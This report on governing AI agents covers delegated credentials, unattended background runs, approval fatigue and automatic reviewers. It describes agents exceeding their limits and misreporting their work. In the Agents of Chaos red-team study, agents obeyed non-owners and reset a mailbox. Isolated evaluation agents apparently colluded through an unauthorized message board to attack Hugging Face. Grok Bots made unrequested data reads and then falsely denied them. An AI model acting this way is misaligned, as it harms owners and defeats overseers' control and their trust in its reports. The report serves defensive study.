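*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) examines how well existing software controls access when agents pass work to each other. It assumes that an attacker controls everything the model writes. Even then, a well-governed agent must stay within the authority delegated to it, be unable to use a stolen credential elsewhere, and leave a traceable record.

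They considered four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that gains permissions through prompt injection, and a compromised helper with too much access. From these they derived eight requirements. The last column shows how they scored MCP's authorization rules of July 2026:

| Requirement | Meaning | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| R1: Chain of delegation | Each agent's authority traces back to a person's grant | Partial |
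| R2: Narrowing | Each handover can only reduce access | Absent |
| R3: Bound credentials | A token works only for the program that received it | Partial |
| R4: Short lifetimes | Tokens expire quickly | Met |
| R5: Rotation | Keys and secrets change automatically | Partial or absent |
| R6: Revocation | Withdrawn access stops promptly everywhere | Partial or absent |
| R7: Audit | A tamper-evident log ties each action to its chain | Absent or partial |
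| R8: Outside enforcement | A component other than the model makes the decision | Partial |

The three double entries reflect disagreements between the paper's tables. The full mark for short token lifetimes also seems generous, since MCP recommends short-lived tokens but sets no maximum.

Three popular tools for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, met none of the requirements by default and were vulnerable to all four threats. MCP was vulnerable to three of the threats and partly protected against the fourth, stolen tokens. None of the three tools claims to control access, so their results mainly show that developers have to add the controls themselves.

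The evidence behind the scores is uneven. Dantuluri and Sundi ran only LangGraph, with a script in place of the model. They inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and scored MCP from its written rules. They did not score Microsoft's agent identities. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product for controlling agents, so they have a commercial interest in finding gaps.

The problem may be even worse in practice than their point about MCP's written rules suggests. They cite a separate survey, by Zhou and colleagues, of 7,973 remote MCP servers in use. More than 40% offered tools without any authentication, and all 119 servers tested for OAuth flaws had at least one.

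#### A broker that narrows each handover

Dantuluri and Sundi also built a *broker*, an enforcement point of about 160 lines of code. Whenever one agent hands work to another, the broker issues a new token that covers only the delegated work, expires soon and works only for the receiving agent. The broker checks the token at every tool call and records the chain of delegation.

In 2,000 simulated handovers, a compromised helper with an ordinary broad token could perform all 8,100 actions in the test environment, compared with an average of 1.5 when the broker was used. The broker also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens the researchers tried. Each check took about 2.6 millionths of a second, so speed is no obstacle to this kind of control.

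As with DelegateGuard, the main result follows from the design. The simulation also supplied the correct grant for each helper and used no live model.

The researchers report that the broker blocks all four threats, but it can stop a confused deputy only if the misuse goes beyond the delegated job. It can't evaluate the content of a permitted message, and DelegateGuard has the same limit. A thief who can impersonate an agent can also use that agent's stolen token, so the design depends on reliably identifying each program.

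### Anyone can write to the agent

Giving an agent its own account reduces the private data an attacker can reach, but the attacker can still email it a prompt injection if its mailbox accepts mail from strangers, as an agent's mailbox does. Even mail the owner forwards can contain a prompt injection from the original sender.

xAI restricts what incoming mail can trigger. A new message to the bots' address doesn't start any work unless the user has set up a routine for it, and a routine can respond only to chosen senders. If a routine writes an email, the email stays a draft until the user presses Send. xAI also says that instructions in other people's messages never count as the user's permission. The draft rule is the stronger protection if the software enforces it, because it doesn't depend on the model recognizing whose instructions it is reading.

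*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, tested what happens when such restrictions are missing. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers tried to manipulate six OpenClaw agents. Each agent had an owner, a separate virtual machine and its own email account, and joined conversations on the chat service Discord. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers documented 11 cases, in which agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information and took destructive actions on their systems.

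In one case, Natalie Shapira asked Chris Wendler's agent, Ash, to keep a fictional password secret. When Ash revealed that a secret existed, Shapira told it to delete the email that contained the password. Ash had no tool for deleting mail. When she kept pressing, it suggested resetting the whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. She approved, then approved again when Ash asked her to confirm. Ash reset the account and lost access to its mail.

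The confirmation didn't protect Wendler, because Ash asked Shapira for it. An approval protects an owner only if the request goes to the owner, and a program outside the model has to enforce this. The separate account did limit the damage, since the mailbox Ash lost was its own.

Shapira and colleagues chose conditions that made failure more likely. They gave the agents unrestricted use of the command line and let them edit their own operating instructions. They also ignored OpenClaw's security warnings that its agents aren't meant to serve several people and that untrusted people shouldn't have direct access to them. The study was designed to find weaknesses, so it gives no failure rates, and newer models may be better at recognizing their owners. It does show that giving an agent its own account didn't ensure that it obeyed the right people.

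### When the agent has more access than the person asking

An agent that impersonates its user can't do more than that user can. Giving the agent its own permissions removes this safeguard, because someone with less access can ask it to do things they aren't permitted to do themselves.

*An AI agent is not a service app* (Okta, 2026) describes a demonstration on an MCP server for financial data. Okta registered an agent as an ordinary service application, and the agent bypassed the restrictions on individual users, giving a standard employee access that those restrictions should have blocked. Okta recommends an identity designed for agents, which it sells, but a new kind of identity would not help if it came with the same broad permissions. The service also has to check what the person asking is allowed to see.

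One agent can exploit another in the same way. Suppose the five-connector assistant can't open the employer's payroll records, but it can send messages to a reporting agent that can. Once hijacked, the assistant asks the reporting agent for a salary list "for Friday's meeting". If the payroll service checks only the reporting agent's permissions, it supplies the list, and the reporting agent passes it on. Neither agent has exceeded its permissions, and the payroll log names only the reporting agent.

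Delegation can prevent this if every token in the chain still lists the owner as its subject. The payroll service would then check the owner's permissions as well as the reporting agent's, and refuse the request. Reducing the token's permissions at each handover, as the broker does, would also stop the assistant from passing on access it never had.

Current products don't carry that information through every chain. When Auth0 documented its exchange, the original subject had to be a user, so an agent acting under its own identity could not start one. In June, Microsoft noted that some policies for communication between agents covered an agent's identity but not its linked user account. When an agent starts work on a schedule, no user has signed in, so there are no user permissions for the next service to check.

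## What agents do when nobody is watching

When an agent starts work on a schedule, its owner may be asleep, in a meeting or on vacation. An *unattended run* is work an agent does that nobody has just requested and nobody is watching. The owner of the five-connector assistant might schedule one every morning to summarize new mail and the day's meetings by breakfast.

### What can start a run

| Trigger | Example | Who decides when the agent runs |
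|---|---|---|
| Schedule | Every weekday at 7:00 | The owner |
| Incoming message or event | An email to the agent's address, or a Slack message with a chosen phrase | Whoever sends it |
| Web request | Another program calls a *webhook*, a web address that starts a run | Anyone with the address and, if the webhook requires one, the key |
| Background check | The vendor's server wakes the agent to look for useful work | The vendor |

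Grok Bot users can set up runs that start on a schedule or in response to a message or web request. According to xAI's *Skills and routines*, each bot can have up to 50 of these "routines". Other vendors offer similar features. Replit's *Routines* describes scheduled runs that can use connected tools, create tasks in other services and send messages.

When a message triggers an agent, the sender chooses when the agent runs and writes the first text it reads. xAI advises against triggers as broad as "every new message", partly because they make the bot more likely to act on irrelevant input.

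Agents can also prompt each other to act. In Grok Bot, one bot can wake another by sending it a message. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* describes an extreme case of agents influencing each other during OpenAI's ExploitGym evaluations, citing an August 2026 investigation by the evaluation group METR. About 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation found a way to communicate through an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent acknowledged in its recorded reasoning that the attack was outside its task, but it continued because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

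### Why closing the laptop doesn't stop the agent

Suppose the assistant writes a morning summary at 7:00, while the owner's laptop is shut. A timer on the vendor's server starts the model. The connector also runs on a server, and if its access token expired overnight, it gets a new one with the refresh token. None of this requires the laptop, the owner's password or another consent screen.

Closing the app doesn't stop Grok Bot's work in the cloud, and Cursor keeps the OAuth tokens on its own connector servers, according to Cursor's *Work with Grok Bot*. A user can send "Stop now" to end the current work, but this doesn't undo anything the bot has already done.

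An agent that runs on the user's computer can work only while that computer is on. Anthropic offers local sessions for Claude Cowork and lets organizations separately control whether sessions can run in the cloud. Turning off cloud sessions should therefore prevent most overnight work.

### NewCore's study of two Grok Bots

In November 2026, the security company NewCore published a study of background checks that its employees had not requested. NewCore gives employees Grok Bot accounts and routes every tool call through its own gateway. When a request needs approval, the gateway holds it and notifies the employee by phone. The gateway refuses the request unless the employee approves it within three minutes.

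Two bots made 31 unprompted requests over five days, according to NewCore's *xAI's Grok Bot Reached for Corporate Data Unprompted, Then Said It Hadn't* (2026). All 31 were attempts to read data, and none succeeded, according to Playtech's *Grok, inteligența artificială a lui Elon Musk, a încercat să acceseze e-mailuri*, which cites the security news site Dark Reading.

The first employee had asked the bot for the day's schedule. A few hours after that conversation ended, the bot tried to read the calendar again. This triggered a notification on the employee's phone, which led NewCore to investigate. The researchers then set up a second bot on another employee's account. About four hours after setup, both bots first tried to read a calendar without being asked. They tried again an hour later and the next morning. One bot made an attempt while its owner's laptop was closed and asleep.

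#### Four refusals

SocialMag's *Grok Bot poursuit ses vérifications malgré les refus répétés d'un salarié* describes how the second employee gave the bot real work. The bot reviewed proposed code changes, looked up related items in the company's tracking tools and sent a summary to Slack. The employee approved each read by phone, and each approval covered only that request.

During the afternoon, the bot also offered to prepare a morning summary, count code changes every evening, repeat other analyses, and accept meeting invitations. The employee declined all four offers. The bot replied, "I won't set that up, and I'll stop offering recurring check-ins," according to Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data*.

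The conversation ended at 16:14. At 07:46 the next morning, the employee's phone showed a request to read the calendar. In two bursts, 15 to 19 hours after the employee's last message, the bot tried to access every application it had ever been connected to: Google Calendar, Drive, Gmail, Slack, GitHub and Notion.

Some reports make this sound more like disobedience than it was. UA.News reported in *Grok Bot AI agent sent 31 data access requests without user commands* that the employee had discovered the background checks and then told the bot four times not to act independently. In NewCore's account, the employee was turning down offers of recurring work and hadn't yet seen that bot make an unrequested read. Even so, the employee had good reason to think the matter was settled.

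#### The bot's denial

When the employee asked about the requests, the bot said it had made none. This was false, but the bot may not have been trying to deceive anyone. According to SocialMag, NewCore thinks the likely reason is that the background cycles were missing from the history the bot could consult. The bot could search that history carefully and still give the wrong answer.

An owner therefore needs a record kept outside the conversation. NewCore found the requests only in its gateway's log and says the platform gives users no record of the background turns. xAI's *Grok Bot for teams and enterprises* describes an optional log for Enterprise customers that covers every tool call and its outcome, but the list of logged events doesn't mention background checks. NewCore doesn't say in its announcement whether it had turned this log on.

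#### How much the study establishes

NewCore sells the kind of gateway that caught these requests, so it benefits if companies worry about them. Its detailed findings cover only two bots, and nobody outside the company has publicly verified the logs. NewCore says it saw the same check-ins on "multiple further accounts" but doesn't say how many.

xAI's support team confirmed that the bots run background checks, but how often they usually do so is much less certain. Every request failed, which may have made the bots try again more often than they would have after a successful read. Because no read succeeded, the study also can't show what the bots would have done with the data.

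### xAI's explanation and the new switch

xAI advertises unprompted work as a feature. Its launch post, xAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), promised that bots would become more proactive over time, "picking up work before you need to ask". xAI's *Create and manage Bots* tells users that their primary bot, the one that coordinates the others, "checks in with you on its own".

A reader could easily take "check-in" to mean that the bot sends messages. NewCore says the documentation did not explain that a check-in could involve reading data from connected apps. xAI has higher standards for routines. Its *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026) says the conversation shows which routines ran, so that the user can review the results. The background checks did not appear in the conversation.

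NewCore contacted xAI support on November 4. Support replied the next day that the checks were part of the product and that neither users nor administrators could turn them off. On November 12, xAI added a switch called "Proactive messages" that lets team administrators stop the checks. The switch is on by default, and it is hard to tell from its name that it also controls access to data.

The switch doesn't give individual users the same control. xAI's *Settings and notifications*, updated the day after the switch appeared, lists a way for users to turn off a bot's notifications, which hides its messages but leaves its background checks running. It lists no way for users to turn off the checks themselves.

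### Why a refusal in chat left the permission in place

The employee's refusals affected only the conversation. The connectors stayed connected, their tokens still allowed read access, and the timer that started the checks ran on a server regardless of what was said in the chat. Even a model that followed every instruction could not have turned off that timer by agreeing to stop.

The 31 requests were reads, so they wouldn't count as delegated-scope violations under Kanchi's definition. They were still outside the assigned task, because the employee had approved particular reads for particular jobs, and those jobs were finished.

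Disconnecting the apps would have ended the bot's access. A rule in Auto Review, the system that checks Grok Bot's actions before they run, might also have helped. Users can tell Auto Review to ask them before a certain kind of action, such as reading mail, but it uses a model to judge which actions match a rule, so it could miss some. If it asks during background work and nobody answers within 30 minutes, the request expires and the bot doesn't act, according to xAI. NewCore's gateway also treats silence as a refusal, which is the right default when nobody may be there to answer.

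### What an unrequested read exposes

An attacker has more chances to reach an agent that reads data in the background. Suppose a stranger emails the five-connector assistant's owner a message containing planted instructions. If the assistant reads mail only when asked, the attack can't start until the owner requests something that involves that message. If the assistant checks the mailbox by itself, it may find the message at night and act on it before the owner wakes up.

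The consequences depend on what else the agent can do. NewCore's bots attempted only reads, but Playtech noted that the bots' connected apps also let them send email, change calendar events and post to Slack. A hijacked background check could have used those permissions unless another safeguard had stopped it.

A background read also copies data to the vendor, even if the agent never mentions it to anyone, and that data may stay in the vendor's transcripts and logs. NewCore cites a recent breach at Fireworks AI that became worse because apparently harmless data contained credentials that attackers later used. An old email thread could contain a password that the owner has forgotten about.

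The owner may not know how long such copies last. xAI says Grok Bot requires data storage, but eWeek found in August that the company's terms did not establish which retention period applied to the product.

### Arrakis Security's figures on dormant agents

An agent that rarely runs can still be a risk. In October 2026, Arrakis Security published a 12-week analysis of thousands of agents in its customers' systems. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days, and 44% had not run for 180 days, according to Help Net Security. The dormant agents still had their credentials and connections.

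Some of these agents may still be in use. One that prepares a quarterly report runs about every 90 days, so the 60-day measure would count it as dormant. The 180-day figure is better evidence that people have abandoned an agent, though it would still include one that prepares an annual report. Tal Baron, the chief executive of Arrakis, said the problem is that in most companies nobody owns the agent, so nobody removes its access.

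About a quarter of the dormant agents, or roughly 19 of every 100 enabled agents, would start if someone outside the organization sent a request to an unsigned webhook. An unsigned webhook doesn't require proof of who sent a request, so anyone who knows its web address may be able to start the agent. The attacker doesn't need the agent's credentials, because the agent uses them itself once it's running.

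Arrakis found at least one unsecured trigger on 22.9% of the agents it examined. The flaws included missing signatures, accepting requests from addresses the agent should have rejected, and accepting a copy of an earlier request. Grok Bot's webhooks are better protected than an open address because the sender has to include a secret key.

Another weakness was that 19% of agents' configurations contained API keys or tokens that never expired. Seventy percent of agents connected to a service that Arrakis considered sensitive, such as cloud storage. Almost none of those connections had "verified" protection against data loss, though the rest may have had protection that wasn't verified.

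Arrakis has a commercial interest in these findings, and it counted weaknesses rather than break-ins. Many companies could plausibly have agents they have forgotten about whose credentials still work, but Arrakis's customers may not be typical, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

### Revoking access and deleting copies

Once an owner finds a forgotten agent, they have to stop its runs, end its access to each service and delete the data it has kept. A control that does one of these often leaves the others undone, as with Grok Bot:

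| Action | Does it stop runs? | Does it end access to services? | Does it delete copies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the app | No | No | No |
| Hide a bot | No | No | No |
| Reset a conversation | No | No | Only the conversation history |
| Delete a bot | Its routines stop | No, the apps stay connected for other bots | Conversations, memory and attachments, but not files on the shared computer |
| Revoke a connector at the service | No | Yes, for that service | No |
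| Terminate a bot's computer (administrators only) | Only the current work | No | No |

Deleting a bot may also leave copies on the vendor's servers, and the vendor's terms determine how long the vendor keeps them. Enterprise administrators can set Grok Bot to delete messages automatically after 30 to 365 days, but this is off by default.

According to an entry in an incident database, Instinct acted on email data after its user had revoked its access to Google. The case illustrates why deletion matters, but the entry is weak evidence of what happened inside the product. Instinct's logs, or an independent test with a marked email, could show whether the agent used a stored copy or still had a working token. Google would have to block a working token, while only whoever ran Instinct could delete a stored copy.

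To end an agent's access, an owner should first revoke it at the service, which prevents new copies, and then delete existing copies through the agent's vendor. Deleting the agent first may remove the record of which services it was connected to.

### Comparing the remedies

Several kinds of limit can restrict unattended runs without depending on the model. The table compares how they would affect Grok Bot's background checks and a forgotten agent with an open webhook:

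| Remedy | Grok Bot's background checks | Forgotten agent with an open webhook |
|---|---|---|
| Access expires after 30 days | They continue until then | It loses access after 30 days |
| New credential for each run | They fail if the owner must authorize each run | It gets no access unless the issuer accepts the webhook's request |
| Access only from 8:00 to 18:00 | Overnight checks fail, but daytime ones succeed | An attacker has to wait until morning |
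| Limit on requests per hour | They probably stay below it | An attacker can do less damage per hour |
| Stop control at the service | They fail once the owner uses it | It loses access once somebody uses it |

Expiry works best against forgotten agents. It would not have prevented the NewCore bots' first requests, which came about four hours after setup. The countdown should run from the last time a person used the agent or renewed its permission. If it restarts whenever the agent uses its access, background checks can keep the access from ever expiring. xAI's optional deletion of inactive bots, for example, counts from the last time anyone messaged the bot. Expiry can interrupt useful work, so the owner of an agent that produces a quarterly report would need a reminder before its access ended.

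**Credentials for each run** can replace the standing access that makes background checks possible. The issuer can grant them only for a new request from the owner or a routine the owner has approved. A background check would then start without a credential for the owner's mail, unless the issuer accepts the vendor's own trigger as sufficient authorization.

**Time windows** are simple but crude. A limit of 8:00 to 18:00 would have stopped the request at 7:46. But the bot was still making requests about 19 hours after the employee's last message, which was around 11:00. A window also blocks the owner's legitimate evening work.

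**Rate limits** help against an agent that gets stuck in a loop or copies an entire mailbox. The NewCore bots averaged about three unrequested reads a day each, far too few for an ordinary limit to catch. xAI limits a user's routines to 300 runs an hour in total, but one run can contain many tool calls. Even a strict limit on tool calls would not have prevented an agent from deleting PocketOS's database, because the deletion took a single request.

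A stop control at the service works even if the agent ignores its owner. Summer Yue's attempts to stop OpenClaw through chat failed, but revoking its token at Google would have blocked further requests to Gmail. The owner of the five-connector assistant might have to revoke access at five services, though, and first has to notice that something is wrong. Depending on the service, an access token the agent already holds may keep working until it expires.

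The owner can combine these remedies for the morning summary. At 7:00, a gateway could issue a 15-minute credential that lets the assistant read mail and the calendar and deliver the summary only to the owner. The gateway would keep the longer-lived tokens, and the run would have no browser and no permission to send mail. A planted instruction could still make the summary misleading, but the hijacked run couldn't forward the owner's mail to a stranger or read the mailbox after 7:15.

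## How much supervision a user can keep up

Many of the safeguards described so far require the owner to approve a request. MCP's step-up authorization opens a consent screen, NewCore's gateway sends a request to a phone, and Meta's Rule of Two relies on a person's approval for many useful agents. These safeguards work only if the owner reads each request and answers it correctly, which nobody can do all day.

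### Four kinds of oversight

A user can approve each action, approve a class of actions in advance, watch the agent and interrupt it, or review its work afterwards.

| Kind of oversight | What it needs from the user | Harm it can still stop |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Attention to every request, soon after it arrives | Any harm the user can recognize from the request |
| Approving a class in advance | A good guess about which actions will come up | Anything in a blocked class, but nothing in an allowed one |
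| Watching and interrupting | Constant presence and a stop control that works | The rest of a long series of actions, but not a single fast one |
| Reviewing afterwards | A reliable record and time to read it | Changes the owner can undo, and repeats of the same mistake |

The owner of the five-connector assistant can review a bad contract edit the next day and restore the old version, but if the assistant emails the contract to the wrong person, the owner will find the leak in review and be unable to recall the message. Watching the agent work may not prevent damage either. Summer Yue saw OpenClaw deleting her inbox but couldn't stop it from her phone. During an unattended run, a request for approval may wait until morning, so the owner has to rely mostly on rules set in advance and on later review.

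Most people combine several ways of supervising an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners who use agents and a survey of 115. In the survey, 69.2% said they interrupt or redirect an agent when necessary, 52.3% check the result at the end, 50.5% set limits before the agent starts, and 40.2% let it run with little active monitoring.

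### An approval budget

Suppose the assistant makes 120 tool calls a day, and the owner needs 20 seconds to read and answer each approval request. Reviewing every call takes 40 minutes a day (120 × 20 = 2,400 seconds). If one call in ten is a write, reviewing only the writes takes 4 minutes (12 × 20 = 240 seconds).

The interruptions may bother the owner more than the total time spent approving requests. Over an eight-hour day, an owner who approves every action gets a request every 4 minutes, while one who approves only writes gets a request every 40 minutes. With five such assistants, an owner would spend 20 minutes a day approving writes alone.

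If users approve only write actions, an agent can still send data out by opening a web address. A fixed list of permitted sites protects against this better than asking users to approve every page.

### How carefully programmers approve

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users may read plans more closely than prompts, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

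Anthropic tested attention directly in a study of 1,053 paid professional testers. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An owner who approved each of the assistant's 120 daily tool calls would pass 50 prompts before the day was half over.

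The testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. Some of the decline may also arise because people who click quickly see more prompts. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since it used the results to justify replacing manual approval with its own automatic reviewer. People protecting their own work may well do better, but it would have to be several times better before routine manual approval became a dependable safeguard.

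Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

Users also give the agent more freedom as they gain experience. The Decoder reported Anthropic data from February 2026 in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* interprets this as growing trust. But manual approval was the default, and Anthropic's text, reposted as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), acknowledges that some users may have changed the setting to suit their preferences.

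People describe themselves as more careful than these figures suggest. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee with three hours to deliver some work said they read nothing and just tested the result. The researchers warn developers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect fatigue or a deadline.

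*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that poor user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some reports involved both. Because the sample includes only cases where harm occurred, it doesn't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

### People outside software

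*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 US residents who don't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were needed for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget.

One group decided on every action. A second group decided only on actions that an automatic reviewer passed to them. The third group began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information.

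| Average per person | Every action | Automatic review first | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setup | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Advance rules gave the weakest protection because people set 114 of 140 rules to "ask" instead of deciding in advance. When the assistant then asked about unrequested actions, they approved 133 of 199. All the private-data actions in the test were unrequested, so "never" would have stopped them without blocking anything people had requested, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. Yan concludes that "ask" is not a neutral compromise, because it postpones the decision to a moment when people often say yes.

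The automatic reviewer had referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved them 46% of the time. People in all three groups still reported feeling highly in control.

The difference between the advance-rules group and the group that decided everything remained significant after statistical correction, but the difference between the advance-rules and automatic-review groups did not. Yan recruited extra people for the advance-rules group only, but the pattern was similar among those originally assigned at random. The blocking rates probably understate how well people judged, since some unrequested actions were harmless. Of the 34 people asked about everything, 30 approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, but 12 also let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet without having been asked to.

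Findings about programmers apply only partly to other users. Both groups approved many actions they should have questioned, so this weakness is probably general. The rates are not comparable, because Anthropic's testers had to notice one dangerous command among many routine ones, while Yan's participants read at most 18 plain descriptions, too few for much fatigue to build up. Those of Yan's participants who decided on every action spent about 8 seconds on each, well below the 20 seconds budgeted above.

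Programmers can also often work in an isolated copy and restore old versions of their code, but neither helps someone whose agent has sent an email. Their preferences are a poor guide too, since 58.9% of respondents in the survey of programmers said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, which a personal assistant needs. Neither study observed people managing their own mail and money over several months.

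### When an approval rule depends on the wrong thing

Even an attentive owner can't refuse an action that doesn't trigger a request. Annica Benning, for example, had returned a swimsuit and wanted to see other options from the same shop. Her Instinct agent picked a bikini and sent an approval link, but by her account the order went through without her consent and she couldn't cancel it, Mint reported.

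If Benning is right that Instinct asks about card payments but not store credit, the rule depended on the payment method when it should have depended on the purchase, because the store credit she lost also had value.

The same rule would miss gift cards, loyalty points and free trials that turn into subscriptions. It would also miss the restaurant table that Benning's agent booked, which required no payment at the time but carried a no-show fee. If the rule is instead based on the amount, and the agent has to ask before spending more than $50, it can still place ten orders of $45 without asking, so the owner also needs a daily limit.

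A better rule is for the agent to ask before any action that spends or commits the owner's money. This is harder to enforce, because a browser agent buys things by clicking a button, and the software has to recognize that click as a purchase. On an unfamiliar shopping site, it is safer not to leave the agent signed in to an account that holds credit or a saved card.

### What a usable request shows

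Many approval prompts show a command and leave the user to work out its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but authorizes whatever code the script contains. "Allow the mail connector to send a message?" has the same problem. A usable request shows the actual effect, the recipient and the data:

> Send "Lease 2026.pdf" to accounts@harcourt.example? You have never written to this address. The file contains your bank details. You can't take this message back.

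As with requests for more access, this text should come from the enforcement point, not the agent, which may be hijacked. The approval should cover only that exact message, so the agent has to ask again if it changes the recipient or the attachment.

The warning about taking the message back follows a recommendation by Salerno and colleagues that prompts show whether and how the user can undo an action. Irreversible actions could then get stronger warnings, while routine ones interrupt the user less. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel.

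Clear wording isn't enough, though. Yan's requests gave the data, recipient or amount in plain language, and people still approved many actions outside the task. Showing the owner's original instruction next to the proposed action might help, but neither study tested that.

Permission prompts also need a clearer way for users to refuse. One programmer told Salerno and colleagues that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, stopped asking after it was refused several times but kept working, and the programmer couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. The researchers suggest distinguishing "you may not read my passwords file" from "do not attempt anything that requires my password". A gateway can easily enforce the first, but enforcing the second requires some judgment about what each action is for.

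### Why the log should come from the service or gateway

An agent's account of its work can be wrong, so the owner needs a record that the agent can't write or edit. For example, a Grok Bot denied making requests that NewCore's gateway had recorded. The service's log covers every request that reached the service, including any that bypassed the gateway. The gateway's log also includes requests the gateway refused, and can identify which agent made them.

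A mailbox's Sent folder is not a reliable record of what an agent has sent. An agent with Gmail's modify scope can move sent messages to the trash, so a hijacked agent could hide them from an owner who checks only the Sent folder.

The NSA wants MCP server logs to show a traceable sequence of actions across sessions, along with authorization failures. In the programmers' survey, 57.9% asked for persistent information or audit logs, but 42.1% said they sometimes skip the agent's displayed reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. The owner of the five-connector assistant could limit daily review to the 12 writes and any refused requests, and keep the other entries in case something goes wrong.

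### Automatic reviewers

An automatic reviewer is a separate model that checks an agent's actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Leaving out the explanations makes it harder for the agent to persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. The reviewer also never sees text planted in the tool results.

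The reviewer first uses a quick filter to flag anything suspicious, then a slower check to decide whether to block it. Some actions, such as reading files and editing them inside the project folder, skip the reviewer. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to step in. In an unattended run with no way to ask anyone, the program stops.

Its published error rates vary widely with the test:

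| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | Missed 11% |
| Attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | Missed 12%, then 7% after improvements |

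With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented. For example, it took "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a project's history.

*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an outside test, found a much higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous requests. The rate was 81% across 128 scenarios, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Many of the risky actions were file edits that never reached the reviewer, so the figure partly reflects which actions Anthropic chose to exempt from review. Anthropic has since strengthened the system.

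Even so, the reviewer did far better than people in the study with paid testers. It allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and people caught only 6 of those. Requiring approval from both would have reduced the misses from 11.0% to 10.4%. A second check by someone clicking through prompts adds very little, though a careful reader might add much more. Anthropic acknowledges that its reviewer is not a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

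Results from real use also favor the reviewer, but they are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the reviewer. Users chose their own settings, so the groups may have been doing different work, and the harm was graded by a model.

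With the reviewer, Claude also works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. This saves time, but a mistake the reviewer misses can go unnoticed for longer.

Anthropic made the reviewer the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans in August 2026. On October 22, it announced that most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans would follow a week later. Engadget had earlier advised people who connect Gmail to keep the old default, under which Claude asks before sending. Anyone who followed that advice may want to check that the setting still applies. The error rates above are all for coding, so they don't show how often the reviewer would let through an email to the wrong person.

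### The joint government guidance

In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. The NSA (2026), one of the six, announced the joint guidance on April 30.

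They wrote this for governments, critical infrastructure and industry. A person who followed it strictly couldn't connect an ordinary mailbox, which contains private messages and password resets. Some of the other recommendations have a practical equivalent on a small scale:

| Recommendation | What one person or a small firm can do |
|---|---|
| Only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks | Share selected messages and one folder instead of whole accounts |
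| Live monitoring and interruption | Turn on alerts for purchases and file sharing, and learn how to disconnect each service |
| Human approval before high-impact actions, under rules the agent doesn't set | Choose the approval settings before connecting anything, then test them with a harmless message |
| No write access to logs, and checks of agents' reports against system logs | Compare the agent's summary with the service's activity page every so often |
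| Credentials that expire when the job is complete | Disconnect a service after a one-off task |
| Ways to reverse the agent's actions | Keep a backup in an account the agent can't reach |
| Simulated attacks and outside security reviews | Look for a vendor that publishes the results of such tests |

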